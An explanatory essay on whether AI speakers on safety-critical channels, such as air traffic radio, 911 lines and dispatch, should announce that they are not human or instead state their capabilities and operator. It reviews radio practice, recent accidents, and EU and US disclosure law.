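# Whether AI agents should identify themselves on shared safety-critical channels

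## How people and machines share a safety-critical channel

A shared safety-critical channel is a radio, phone or chat channel that several parties use, where a false or misunderstood message can cause serious harm. On air traffic radio, the clearest example, one controller and a changing group of pilots share a frequency, and aircraft stay apart largely because everyone hears the same words and understands them the same way. Other examples are emergency phone lines and the chat channels on which firms trade and negotiate, although the harm on those chat channels is usually financial.

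Until recently, people composed nearly every message on these channels. AI speakers, meaning AI systems that compose and send their own voice or text messages, have now begun to take calls from the public and talk to controllers in flight tests. Some argue that every AI speaker should tell the people on the channel that it is not human. Others think listeners mainly need to know what the speaker can do and who operates it. There is also a case for an AI speaker not saying it is a machine where saying so makes people and machines work together less well. The right choice depends largely on what listeners already learn from a message, and from whom.

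### One exchange on the radio

In June 2023 a Cessna Caravan was flying cargo routes out of Fairbanks, Alaska, with test software from Merlin, a Boston company building an autonomous pilot. Before one departure, according to the transcript in Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023), the controller called the aircraft "November three Charlie Bravo" and said, "runway two zero right taxi via correction runway two zero right at papa". The controller then gave the taxi route, Alpha, and asked the crew to verify that they had Kilo, the current edition of the airport's recorded information.

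On the radio, a call sign identifies the aircraft, whoever is flying it. "November three Charlie Bravo", for example, is short for the registration N713CB. Controllers likewise identify themselves by station, such as "Fairbanks Tower" or "Fairbanks Ground". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Radio and Interphone Communications* lets controllers use a pilot's name to identify an aircraft only in special or emergency situations. On phone lines between control facilities, however, controllers end each call with their own operating initials, so that a particular person is accountable for the message.

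The instruction comes next, but the controller interrupts it with a correction. The controller had started giving the taxi route before saying where on the runway the aircraft should go, and said "correction" to cancel the false start.

The pilot then gives a readback, repeating the instruction so that the controller can catch an error. In this case the readback would be "Runway two zero right at Papa, taxi via Alpha, three Charlie Bravo." The FAA requires controllers to check that a readback is correct and includes the call sign. Fairbanks also has a runway two zero left, and during the same series of flights a controller had to ask the Caravan's crew which runway they meant.

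Communication errors are rare per message, but they matter. *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995) cites one study that put the readback error rate below one per cent, and another that found problems in passing information in over 70% of the incident reports it covered. Even a correct readback shows only that the words arrived, not that the speaker can carry out the instruction.

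### What everyone else hears

Most of the radio traffic a pilot hears is neither from nor for their own aircraft. During twelve of the Alaska flights, Merlin's equipment detected 4,102 radio utterances. Of these, 11% were meant for the Caravan, 17% came from it, and nearly three quarters passed between other stations. Pilots call this last group "party line" information and use it to work out who is ahead of them, where the storms are and whether the runway is clear.

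Hansman and colleagues asked pilots to rate such items on a five-point scale. Across all items, pilots chose the top rating, "critical", in 42% of answers and the next one down in 28%. Ratings were highest close to the airport and lowest in cruise. The researchers then scripted nine events into the background chatter of a flight simulator and observed how seven airline crews responded. Every crew whose response they scored acted on an overheard report of windshear on final approach. All seven crews also noticed from overheard calls that the aircraft ahead had not cleared the landing runway, but none acted on that information alone. In another event, an aircraft crossed the runway in front of a crew that was lined up for take-off and busy. None of the six crews scored on the event noticed the radio calls.

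One explanation the researchers offered for the inaction is that crews with only overheard evidence were reluctant to suggest that a controller had made a mistake. If so, how pilots respond to an overheard message depends partly on what they assume about the people talking. Those assumptions may be wrong for an AI, and a listener who does not know that the speaker is an AI has no reason to revise them.

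Overheard messages can also mislead crews. Neumeier and Mitman, in *Flight Deck Party Line/Situational Awareness*, searched US incident reports and found crews making dangerous decisions based on messages that were inaccurate or that they had misunderstood. In almost half of the cases where the crew's own action was the error, the crew followed a clearance they were not authorised to follow, after a mix-up between similar call signs.

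A recent runway collision shows how much can depend on naming the recipient of a radio call. On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet struck a fire truck on a runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing both pilots. The controller had cleared the truck to cross moments earlier, then tried to stop it. PBS's *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* reports that one of the truck's crew heard "stop, stop" but didn't know whom the controller meant until hearing "Truck 1", when the truck was already on the runway. Another emergency vehicle had tried to call the tower, but a simultaneous transmission covered the call, according to CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message*.

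The other accident was the midair collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. Helicopters and airplanes there used separate frequencies, so each crew could hear the tower but not the other crew's replies. Less than 20 seconds before impact, the tower told the helicopter to "pass behind" the jet, but a 0.8-second press of the helicopter's microphone key blocked those words, according to Midwest Flyer's *Black Hawk Crew May Have Missed ATC Transmission*. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the split frequencies and blocked transmissions had added to the risk.

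Any rule on identification has to let listeners know at once which station is speaking and which one the message is for. It also has to keep transmissions short, because a voice frequency carries only one at a time and each added word takes up airtime that somebody else may need.

### Where AI speakers are in late 2026

Merlin wants software to take over the pilot's side of radio conversations with controllers. In Alaska, the software only transcribed the radio and picked out commands, while the human pilot did all the talking. By 2026 it could reply. Muntean's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a test flight over Rhode Island on which the system answered a mock controller in a computerised female voice. The test pilot said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned.

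In August 2026 New Zealand's aviation authority finished reviewing the test evidence for Merlin's communication software, one stage short of final compliance, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The company and the authority have also agreed on what evidence regulators will need to judge the machine-learning part. Neither step amounts to certification, according to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*. Merlin expects its first operational system within three years. Its competitor Reliable Robotics is automating the same type of aircraft but leaves the radio to a person on the ground.

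*Autonomous Aircraft Tune In To CTAF* (Walsh, 2026) describes a system that Georgia Tech researchers are developing to interpret pilots' calls at airports without a tower, where pilots coordinate by announcing their intentions and listening to one another instead of relying on a controller. Automated speech has already been broadcast on live frequencies in at least one real emergency, when Garmin's Autoland system landed an aircraft in 2025.

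Work on using language models as air traffic controllers is still in simulation. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the controller's role, using text. The pilot's lines came from a real flight around San Francisco Bay, 36 exchanges long, and the researchers compared each model's replies with what the human controllers had said. The models reliably produced the form of controller speech but fell short on its content. In one exchange, a model answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and passed the aircraft to Hayward on a new frequency. This was partly because a model's own errors accumulated over the conversation, and performance recovered when the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real ones. The test included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed,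 so the size of the gap may be out of date. This kind of error still matters because a pilot who hears correct phraseology has little reason to doubt the content.

Other systems make a controller's decisions without talking. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, one rule-based and one built on an optimisation algorithm, on exercises from the basic course for British controllers. Human instructors graded the agents. The study excluded radio communication, and the agents sent instructions directly to the simulator's software. In *ASTRA* (2026), AI voices instead play the pilots so that trainee controllers can practise without human stand-ins.

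The FAA's own AI project, SMART, does not use the radio. It forecasts congestion and proposes routes and departure times before aircraft leave the gate, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. The agency planned to start using it in autumn 2026 (FAA, *MODERN SKIES*, 2026). SMART may well change what controllers decide, but no pilot will ever hear it, so the question of whether it should identify itself on the radio does not arise.

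Members of the public already talk to AI speakers at emergency communications centres, mostly on non-emergency lines. San Diego County put a voice agent on its non-emergency line in March 2026. The line takes up to 400,000 calls a year, and a spokesman said the system "doesn't touch 911 at all", according to Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls*. Toronto's police use the same technology, and Washington state's Tri-Cities area has a similar service. Norcross (2026) reported in *Have a non-emergency?* that Oregon's Willamette Valley centre was still testing its assistant, Ava, in April.

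New Orleans uses an AI speaker on 911 calls under narrow conditions. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, explains that the system answers only when all human operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already on record. It tells callers they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. Callers who say yes hear that the centre knows about the crash and may hang up unless they were involved or have something to add, so some never speak to a person.

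Fewer people hear a phone call than a radio frequency, but others still act on what was said. In Anoka County, Minnesota, a dispatcher who takes over a non-emergency call from the AI assistant will get a transcript, and an employee will review every call the assistant handles, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI Assistants Erica or Eric to Answer Non-emergency Calls in Anoka County* (2026).

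AI agents that negotiate by chat are in ordinary commercial use. In 2021, for example, Walmart began using a chatbot from Pactum to agree terms with suppliers. These exchanges usually involve two parties with no one else listening, and a slow reply does little damage. They are relevant here because much of the research on how people treat a partner they believe to be an AI uses bargaining and cooperation games. Those results may not carry over to a radio frequency.

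### What an AI speaker could identify

"Identify yourself" can mean at least four things. Suppose an AI speaker on a cargo aircraft calls Fairbanks. The first row below is the ordinary call, and each later row adds one item. The wording, the aircraft and the company are invented.

| What the call identifies | The call |
|---|---|
| The aircraft only | "Fairbanks Tower, Caravan four two one Delta Mike, ten miles north, inbound to land." |
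| That the speaker is not human | "Fairbanks Tower, Caravan four two one Delta Mike, **AI pilot**, ten miles north, inbound to land." |
| What it can or cannot do | "Fairbanks Tower, Caravan four two one Delta Mike, **unable visual separation**, ten miles north, inbound to land." |
| Who operates it | "Fairbanks Tower, Caravan four two one Delta Mike, **operated by Northern Freight**, ten miles north, inbound to land." |
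| Which system and version it is | "Fairbanks Tower, Caravan four two one Delta Mike, **Skyhand version two point one**, ten miles north, inbound to land." |

Only the words "AI pilot" are an announcement in the strict sense. They leave the controller to guess what follows from them.

A controller who hears "unable visual separation" knows that the aircraft cannot keep clear of others by sight, and will choose another instruction. Of the 453 messages meant for Merlin's Caravan in Alaska, 28 required the crew to confirm something by eye, usually other traffic, and one was an instruction to keep clear of a C-130 by watching it. Pilots and controllers already put some capability words next to the call sign, such as "heavy" for a large aircraft.

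The operator's name identifies who is responsible for the speaker. Airline call signs already include the company, but the company that flies the aircraft may not be the one that runs the software. The software's version number has almost no immediate use, but an investigator would want it early because every aircraft running the same version may have the same fault.

A listener who knows one of these items can't infer the others from it. Reliable Robotics' radio operator is human but sits on the ground and cannot look out of the aircraft's windows. On the Rhode Island flight, the voice was synthetic, but a pilot on board was watching and had to approve the turn. A rule that required only the words "AI pilot" would flag the Rhode Island aircraft but miss the Reliable Robotics one, whose radio operator cannot look for traffic. In New Orleans, the greeting that Tyler describes names the service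 the caller has reached, which comes close to naming the operator, without indicating that the voice is artificial.

### How it could disclose

An AI speaker can announce itself unprompted, as in the second row of the table. The obvious time is first contact. Controllers already give their facility's name then and may drop it afterwards, and an AI could do the same with its announcement. But a pilot who tunes in a minute later would miss the announcement and hear what sounds like an ordinary station. Repeating it in every message would fix that but use more airtime.

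Another option is for the agent to say nothing at first but answer truthfully when asked. This uses no airtime until someone asks, but it depends on someone suspecting a machine, and people have little reason to suspect a fluent voice. A pilot who is only overhearing is also badly placed to break in with the question. On the New Orleans line, as Tyler describes it, a caller who asked "Are you a robot?" would go back into the queue for a human without getting an answer, because the caller had said something other than yes. A truthful answer matters most where the operator has given the model a persona, often a human one. Names like Erica and Eric are a mild version of this.

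The operator can also add a machine-readable mark to the signal, such as a tag on a text message or a watermark in the audio. Aircraft transponders do something similar by sending a four-digit code that helps a controller's radar display match a blip to a flight. A machine-readable mark could carry all four items, including the version number, without using any airtime, but people would need equipment that can read it. If the tower's display showed the mark and an older cockpit radio did not, the controller would know that an AI was speaking, but nearby pilots would not.

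People can learn that a speaker is an AI without the AI identifying itself. Toronto's police described their call-taking tool in a press release as more of a "technological assistant rather than a person", and the computerised voice on Merlin's test flight was a clue. Both are AI labels in the broad sense of any sign that a speaker is an AI, whoever supplies it. In most experiments on how people react to such labels, the researchers supply them. A participant who reads "your partner is an AI" on a screen before a task is in a different position from a pilot who hears it on final approach.

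## The case for announcing every AI speaker, and the laws that require it

The simplest rule would have every AI speaker tell the people on a channel, unasked, that it is not human. Supporters of this rule have mostly written about cars, phone calls and chatbots, but their reasons fit together into one argument that would cover a radio frequency too:

1. People are entitled to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
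2. They act differently once they know.
3. They often cannot find out for themselves.
4. Asking takes time, which an emergency may not allow.
5. An AI speaker should therefore announce itself before anyone asks.

An AI that answered truthfully when asked would also meet listeners' right to know, but only for those who suspect a machine and have time to ask. The argument depends on the benefits of announcing outweighing the harms, and that may not be true if people cooperate less with a speaker they believe to be an AI.

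### Accidents, counterfeits and agendas

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) based the case for identification on the risk of accidents. He modeled his proposal on a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. He admits that the law held vehicles back more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he thinks the public had a right to a warning while the technology was new. He proposes that designers should make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and that the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine.

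Walsh worries that people will credit a machine with human abilities it lacks, and that "accidents might quickly follow". Most of his examples are about driving. In three of those four, knowing that a car drives itself is a reason to trust it more, because it will stop when the light changes, can see through fog by radar, or won't pull out of turn at a junction. In the fourth, drivers should expect the car to slow down at a diversion while it works out where the road goes. All four depend on what the car can do, which other drivers have to guess from the word "autonomous". An announcement may well change how people act, but it helps only if they guess correctly. Someone who follows closely in fog because they assume the car ahead has radar would be in danger if it has only cameras.

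Walsh, an AI researcher, also describes mistaking a person for a machine. A friend asked him how a self-service checkout recognised fruit and vegetables, and he guessed that an algorithm sorted them by colour and shape. The friend then pointed to a screen behind Walsh that showed a human operator doing it. Synthetic voices have improved a great deal since then, and in experiments on shared tasks people have often failed to tell which partners were AI.

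Asking does not always help either. When Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, a human or an AI, Siri replied with three jokes and did not answer the question. On a radio frequency, the exchange would also have taken up airtime.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about trust. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people," by analogy with counterfeit money, and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. One forged banknote hurts whoever ends up with it, but once forgeries are common, shopkeepers start checking everyone's notes. Dennett expected enormous damage to trust even if people learned to expose the fakes.

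Dennett feared mainly political harms, such as the manipulation of voters, which have little bearing on taxi clearances. The point about trust applies better. Pilots who know that some voices on a frequency are synthetic, but not which ones, may begin to doubt the human voices too. This is probably the best reason to require every AI speaker to identify itself, even those that mislead nobody, because listeners can safely assume an unmarked voice is human only if every AI voice is marked.

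The more reliably honest operators follow such a rule, the more readily people will mistake a dishonest operator's unannounced AI for a human. A reader raised this objection to *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), an essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan. They accept that scammers will ignore their proposal, but expect most AI voices to come from large companies that could follow it.

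They also give another reason for the entitlement, that an AI is "a robot with an agenda set by the person who controls it". Elsewhere in the comment, the same reader points out that a call-centre worker follows an employer's agenda too. A human dispatcher also does. If the agenda is what matters, listeners need to know who the operator is, whether or not the speaker is human.

Walsh ends by imagining a phone message that warns callers about an AI and offers them a real person if they press 1. The entitlement to know is easy to accept there, because knowing gives the caller a choice. A pilot must deal with whoever is working the frequency, so knowing is useful mainly if the pilot can act on it, such as by speaking more plainly or querying an odd instruction sooner.

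### One opening sentence or a continuous cue

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI dispatcher to assign crews over a radio channel with twelve listeners. Ten are paramedics, each in a different ambulance, and the dispatcher will call each of them during the shift. The eleventh is a fire officer from another agency who tunes in ten minutes late. The twelfth is a hospital nurse who never transmits and only wants to know which patients are on the way.

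If the dispatcher opens the shift with "This is an AI dispatcher", everyone except the fire officer hears it. The officer would hear it too if the dispatcher added "AI" to every message. At 200 messages an hour and half a second for the extra word, that would take 100 seconds of airtime an hour. The service could also put the word in the call sign, as in "Metro AI Dispatch", so people hear it whenever the station gives its full name.

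Schneier and Raghavan propose marking the voice itself. They doubt that labels can work for every kind of AI speech, and want a cue that people can recognise in any language from as little as a second of audio. They suggest using a ring modulator, a simple effect that multiplies the voice signal by a low tone, so that the voice wavers many times a second. The tone would be 30 to 80 hertz, and the effect would have a minimum strength of about 20%. *Doctor Who* used the same effect, at around 30 hertz, for the voices of the Daleks. With a cue like this, the fire officer could tell from the dispatcher's first words whether the dispatcher was an AI, and the cue would take no extra airtime.

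But the cue works only if people know what it means. Schneier and Raghavan published audio samples with their essay, and several readers thought they were hearing a bad connection rather than a robot. One reader with slightly poor hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand. Schneier and Raghavan maintain that the effect leaves speech intelligible, but they offer no listening tests. The cue is harder to use on a radio channel, where voices already arrive distorted. A crew that mistakes it for a weak signal will ask for a repeat, which uses up the airtime the cue was supposed to save.

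A dispatcher could use both an opening sentence, which is clear to everyone who hears it, and a cue in the voice, which people can hear whenever they start listening. The dispatcher could use the sentence to explain what the cue means.

### The law in December 2026

Most disclosure laws suit a conversation between one consumer and one bot. The table applies the main ones to the ambulance channel.

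| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | When | Which of the twelve it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The system's provider | People who interact with it directly | By each person's first interaction | The paramedics, and the fire officer if the two speak |
| US federal rules on artificial voices | The caller, who must give an identity but need not mention AI | The person called | Start of the message | None |
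| US federal proposal of 2024 | The caller | The person called | Start of the call | None |
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot to mislead someone into a deal | That person | No set time | None |
| Maine's chatbot law | Businesses trading with consumers | Consumers who could take the bot for a person | No set time | None |
| State laws on companion bots | Providers of the bots | Users | At the start or, in some states, every three hours as well | None |

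#### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. An ambulance service that builds its own AI dispatcher is therefore a provider, but one that buys a finished product has no duty under Article 50(1).

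The fullest guide to the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They give much the same reasons for the duty as the argument above, which are to let people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on the system and adjust their trust in it.

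A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, delayed a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content until 2 December 2026, but only for systems already on the market. The duty to inform people was not delayed and covers both old and new systems. Fines for breaking it can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

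On voice channels, the Commission expects a spoken statement at the start, with reminders in longer interactions where appropriate. Tones may support the statement but cannot replace it, so a ring modulator without a spoken statement would probably not be enough. A capability label would not be enough either, because people must be told explicitly that the speaker is not human. A system must also disclose what it is when someone asks. AI agents that act for somebody, for example by booking or negotiating, must also disclose whom they are acting for.

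The requirement is less clear when others are listening. The European Commission describes direct interaction as a two-way exchange, usually in real time or close to it. Each paramedic meets that description on first talking to the dispatcher, but the nurse, who only overhears, probably does not. If the requirement were applied literally, the dispatcher would announce itself ten times, mostly early in the shift, and everyone else on the channel would hear each announcement. It could then stop, so a fire officer who tuned in later and never transmitted might not hear one at all.

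The Commission also asks for a notice at the start of each "interactive session". That start is easy to identify when someone opens a chat window, but on a radio channel a session could be the whole shift or a single instruction and its readback. If it is the whole shift, people who join the channel later miss the notice, and if it is a single instruction and readback, nearly every exchange has to include one.

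The guidelines do cover people who join late, but mainly for AI-generated content such as deepfake videos. If people may miss the beginning, a notice there is not enough, and they should get another one later where possible. Applying the same principle to live radio would help both the fire officer and the nurse. Currently, the nurse's main protection is the machine-readable mark that the Act requires in synthetic audio, which an ordinary radio cannot read. For this reason, the Commission does not accept such marks as notice under Article 50(1).

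Providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission interprets this exception narrowly and wants almost no doubt to remain. Its examples include in-house assistants that trained staff know to be AI, and the ten paramedics might count as trained staff if the service has briefed them. But if human dispatchers work the same channel, a paramedic could know that the service uses AI without knowing which voice is the AI's. The provider must also consider other people who can be expected to encounter the system, including the fire officer, so briefing employees is unlikely to be enough on a channel that outsiders use.

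A second exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime. It does not extend to services the public uses to report crimes, so an AI that answers a police hotline must still be identifiable as an AI.

#### Federal rules in the United States

The main federal rules on AI voices come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and concern phone calls. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, according to NCLC's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments 2024-2025*. Callers who use AI voices therefore generally need prior consent. They must also identify the person or organisation behind the call at the start of the message, but they do not have to say that the voice is AI-generated.

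Later in 2024 the FCC proposed to go further by requiring callers to disclose at the start of each call that it uses an AI-generated voice (Federal Register, 2024). It also asked whether the disclosure should include a special tone or other signal. The proposal was still unsettled in 2026, according to *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*, a guide from CallSphere, a company that sells voice agents.

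Other recent proposals would loosen the rules on automated calls. In October 2025 the FCC proposed simplifying or removing several of these rules (Hutnik and Wainwright, *Look Who's Calling*, 2025). A year later it took comments on a request to let political groups use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. A spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order (EconoTimes, *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes*, 2026).

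None of this applies to the ambulance channel. The dispatcher is speaking on a radio, not making a phone call, and the consent rule in eCFR's *Delivery restrictions* exempts calls made for emergency purposes anyway. The FCC limited its 2024 proposal to outbound calls to avoid burdening ordinary customer service, so the AI answering some 911 callers in New Orleans would not have to announce itself under it either.

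#### State bot laws

Most state laws concern either sales or companionship. California's applies when someone uses a bot to encourage a commercial transaction and intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that this intent may often be hard to prove. Maine's law, in force since September 2025, does not depend on intent. A business must disclose that it is using a chatbot if a reasonable consumer could think it was a person, but the statute doesn't specify when or how often, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

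A California bill, AB 410, would come much closer to a general rule. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* described it in early 2026 as extending disclosure requirements to anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person. By that description, the bill would cover the AI dispatcher at least when it spoke to a paramedic.

Twelve states have laws on companion bots, which are typically chatbots that maintain a human-like relationship with a user. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* found that all twelve laws require disclosure and that all except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business or certain other narrow purposes. New York's law took effect in November 2025 (Cooley, *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads*, 2025), and Washington's will apply from January 2027 (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion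 Chatbot Law*, 2026).

The companion laws have stricter rules on timing. The law firm ZwillGen lists six states, including New York, where a bot must repeat the notice to all users every three hours. That interval makes sense for someone absorbed in a long conversation, but an ambulance call may end well before the next reminder. Connecticut and Washington also require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a bot from claiming to be human, even when someone asks directly. This rule would be easy to apply to radio, where everyone on the channel would hear the answer.

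### Who tells the people who join late?

All of these laws place the duty on whoever supplies or uses a particular bot. None requires the organisation that runs a channel to warn newcomers that an AI is already on it.

Airports could use their existing recorded information, such as Kilo at Fairbanks, to tell pilots that an AI is working the tower frequency. Pilots would then know before their first call, and the notice would take up no time on the frequency. This would work for an AI dispatcher or controller that stays on one channel, but an AI pilot passing through would still have to announce itself.

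Walsh deliberately includes conversations between machines in his rule. If you send a bot to buy a car, he argues, it should be told whether the dealer is a bot too. The EU's duty leaves out background exchanges between AI systems when the output is not intended to reach people. On a shared channel, however, people hear the exchanges between machines. If the AI dispatcher gave directions to a self-driving ambulance, paramedics nearby might act on what they overheard.

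### Weather broadcasts and negotiators

A rule requiring every AI speaker to announce itself would apply equally to an agent bargaining over a contract and a synthetic voice reading out the wind at an airport. Listeners don't negotiate with the wind report, and it is just as useful without an announcement. Adding one would be a small burden, but people who hear the same notice everywhere may stop paying attention to it. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and wants disclosures to be proportionate to the setting.

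Walsh largely accepts the objection. He allows that people might be happy for weather maps and stock price tables to go unidentified, though perhaps not match reports, and he leaves open exactly where to draw the line. In the EU, Article 50(1) covers only systems that can hold a two-way exchange, so it applies to a negotiating agent but not to a weather broadcast.

This reply is sensible, but it gives up on announcing "every" AI speaker, and two-way exchange is not quite the right test for radio. Garmin's Autoland broadcasts its intentions but, like the weather broadcast, cannot take spoken instructions. Yet a controller who mistakes its voice for a pilot's may waste time giving it instructions, because people expect an aircraft, unlike a weather recording, to answer. A better test is whether, without an announcement, listeners would assume that a person could hear them and act on that assumption.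 This test would exempt the weather broadcast but cover Autoland and the negotiator.

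## The case for stating capability and operator instead

When a controller hears a call, they have to choose an instruction, and a nearby pilot has to decide whether to act. Supporters of capability labels think a speaker should include a word only if it would change one of those decisions. "Not human" often changes neither, and when it does, the reason is usually something more specific that the speaker could say instead, such as being unable to look out of a window. Supporters would add the operator's name because somebody has to answer for the speaker's mistakes, although this can often go in the call sign or a written record.

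Radio rules already work roughly this way. The FAA tells its controllers to transmit only messages that are necessary for air traffic control or otherwise contribute to air safety. The phrase "AI pilot" would have to meet the same standard.

### Words that change the next instruction

The best-known capability label is "heavy". A large aircraft leaves spinning air behind its wings that can roll a smaller one following too closely, so controllers leave a bigger gap. FAA controllers must therefore say "heavy", or "super" for the very largest types, when they talk to or about these aircraft. En route controllers may usually omit the word, but not if the aircraft behind may come closer than five miles. They must also say it when warning a following pilot about the aircraft ahead, so that the person at risk hears it.

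British pilots use several more of these words. The table shows some from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Radiotelephony Manual* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Word | Who uses it | What it means for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| "Heavy" | Large aircraft | Leave a bigger gap behind it |
| "Student" | Student pilots flying alone | Give slower and simpler instructions |
| "Fastjet" | Certain ex-military jets | Expect more than 250 knots at low level |
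| "Alpha", after a police call sign | Police aircraft in an emergency | Give it priority |
| "Unmanned" | Aircraft with no pilot on board | Be aware of this (the manual gives no further instruction) |

Pilots say "Fastjet" only for periods when they intend to exceed 250 knots. The same pilot flying the same jet slowly leaves the word out, because it would make no difference to the controller.

Police call signs also include the operator. In "Police 01 Alpha", the first word identifies the service and the number identifies the aircraft. The pilot adds "Alpha" to request emergency priority and leaves it out on normal-priority flights, so routine calls take no extra airtime. In the United States, "Medevac" similarly identifies an air ambulance. Pilots normally don't give their names on the radio, and doing so would change very little.

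Ground stations have capability labels too. At a British airfield, "Tower" means a licensed air traffic controller, "Information" means a licensed flight information officer, and "Radio" means an operator with only a certificate of competency. A pilot who calls "Borton Radio" knows the person answering can pass on information but cannot clear anyone for take-off. Using a call sign for a purpose other than the one notified is an offence. If an AI answered as "Borton Radio", pilots would already know how much authority it had, which probably matters more to them than whether it was human.

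Pilots generally use these words only on first contact, so someone who tunes in later could miss them, just as they could miss an announcement. The CAA therefore suggests that a student keep using the prefix when pilots joining the airfield's traffic may not know a student is already there. This adds one word to each message, but only while somebody nearby might need it.

### "Remote", "unmanned" and the delay on the link

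"Unmanned" is harder to fit into this argument because it describes what is missing from the cockpit, much as "AI" would, and leaves the controller to work out the implications. The CAA of NZ's *Advisory Circular AC91-9 & AC172-1* (2023) uses a similar word, "Remote", as a prefix in the call signs of remotely piloted aircraft. The rest of the call sign must be unique to the operation, and the CAA of NZ rejects names such as "Phantom" and "Mavic", both common drone models, as too generic.

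A category word like this can still be useful if most members of the category share a limitation that listeners know about. For remotely piloted aircraft, the main limitation is delay. A controller's instruction to turn may reach the remote pilot through a relay, and the pilot's command then has to travel over a radio or satellite link before the aircraft starts to turn.

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, warned in its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015) that instructions such as "expedite" and "immediate" might often be impractical for remotely piloted aircraft. It also wanted controllers to know how fast each type flies, climbs and turns, and how long it takes to respond. But it recommended keeping procedures identical to those for other aircraft as far as practicable.

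That recommendation may not work because of the delay on the link. Eugenio Diotalevi represents the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, on the ICAO panel that writes standards for remotely piloted aircraft. According to his *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), the panel has always assumed that introducing these aircraft would be "transparent for ATC", meaning that controllers could treat them like any other traffic. The panel is now checking whether current separation standards leave enough room for the delay. The results are unpublished, but Diotalevi thinks there is a real possibility that these aircraft will need wider separation, especially in the busy airspace around airports. In his personal opinion, this would be "a major defeat" for the panel, which IFATCA has been warning since 2018.

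At 180 knots, an aircraft covers about 93 metres a second, so an illustrative three-second delay would take it about 280 metres further before it began to turn. That is small next to the three nautical miles controllers commonly keep between aircraft near airports. But they also rely on that gap to absorb slow replies, missed calls and other errors, so it isn't obvious whether the delay would matter.

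If the panel finds that wider separation is necessary, controllers who hear "Remote" will leave a bigger gap, much as they do for "heavy". If current standards already allow enough room, the word will matter less, but it will still remind controllers not to count on an instant response.

Countries may not have a common approach for some time. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the new operating rules for international flights until November 2030, and ICAO's Council will decide. Meanwhile, controllers in Britain will hear "Unmanned" and controllers in New Zealand will hear "Remote".

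The panel has also approved a much more specific phrase, "lost C2 link", for some encounters in which a military aircraft intercepts a remotely piloted one. C2 stands for command and control, and without this link the remote pilot cannot steer the aircraft. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system may still be working, so the aircraft could swerve away from the interceptor without warning. An intercepting pilot who hears the phrase has good reason to keep their distance.

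None of these words would tell a controller whether an AI was flying. Merlin's software runs on board the aircraft, so it doesn't have to wait for a link, but Reliable Robotics' human operator is on the ground and does have to wait. If the concern is delay, "Remote" would be more useful to controllers than "AI", because it would identify the Reliable Robotics aircraft rather than Merlin's.

### Flags on trading orders

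Financial market rules can require detailed identification without requiring disclosure to the other party in a trade. The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014) requires a regulated market to be able to tell which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one and who initiated it. Trading firms supply this information by flagging their orders, and regulators can request it from the market. The directive doesn't require anyone to share it with the buyer or seller on the other side.

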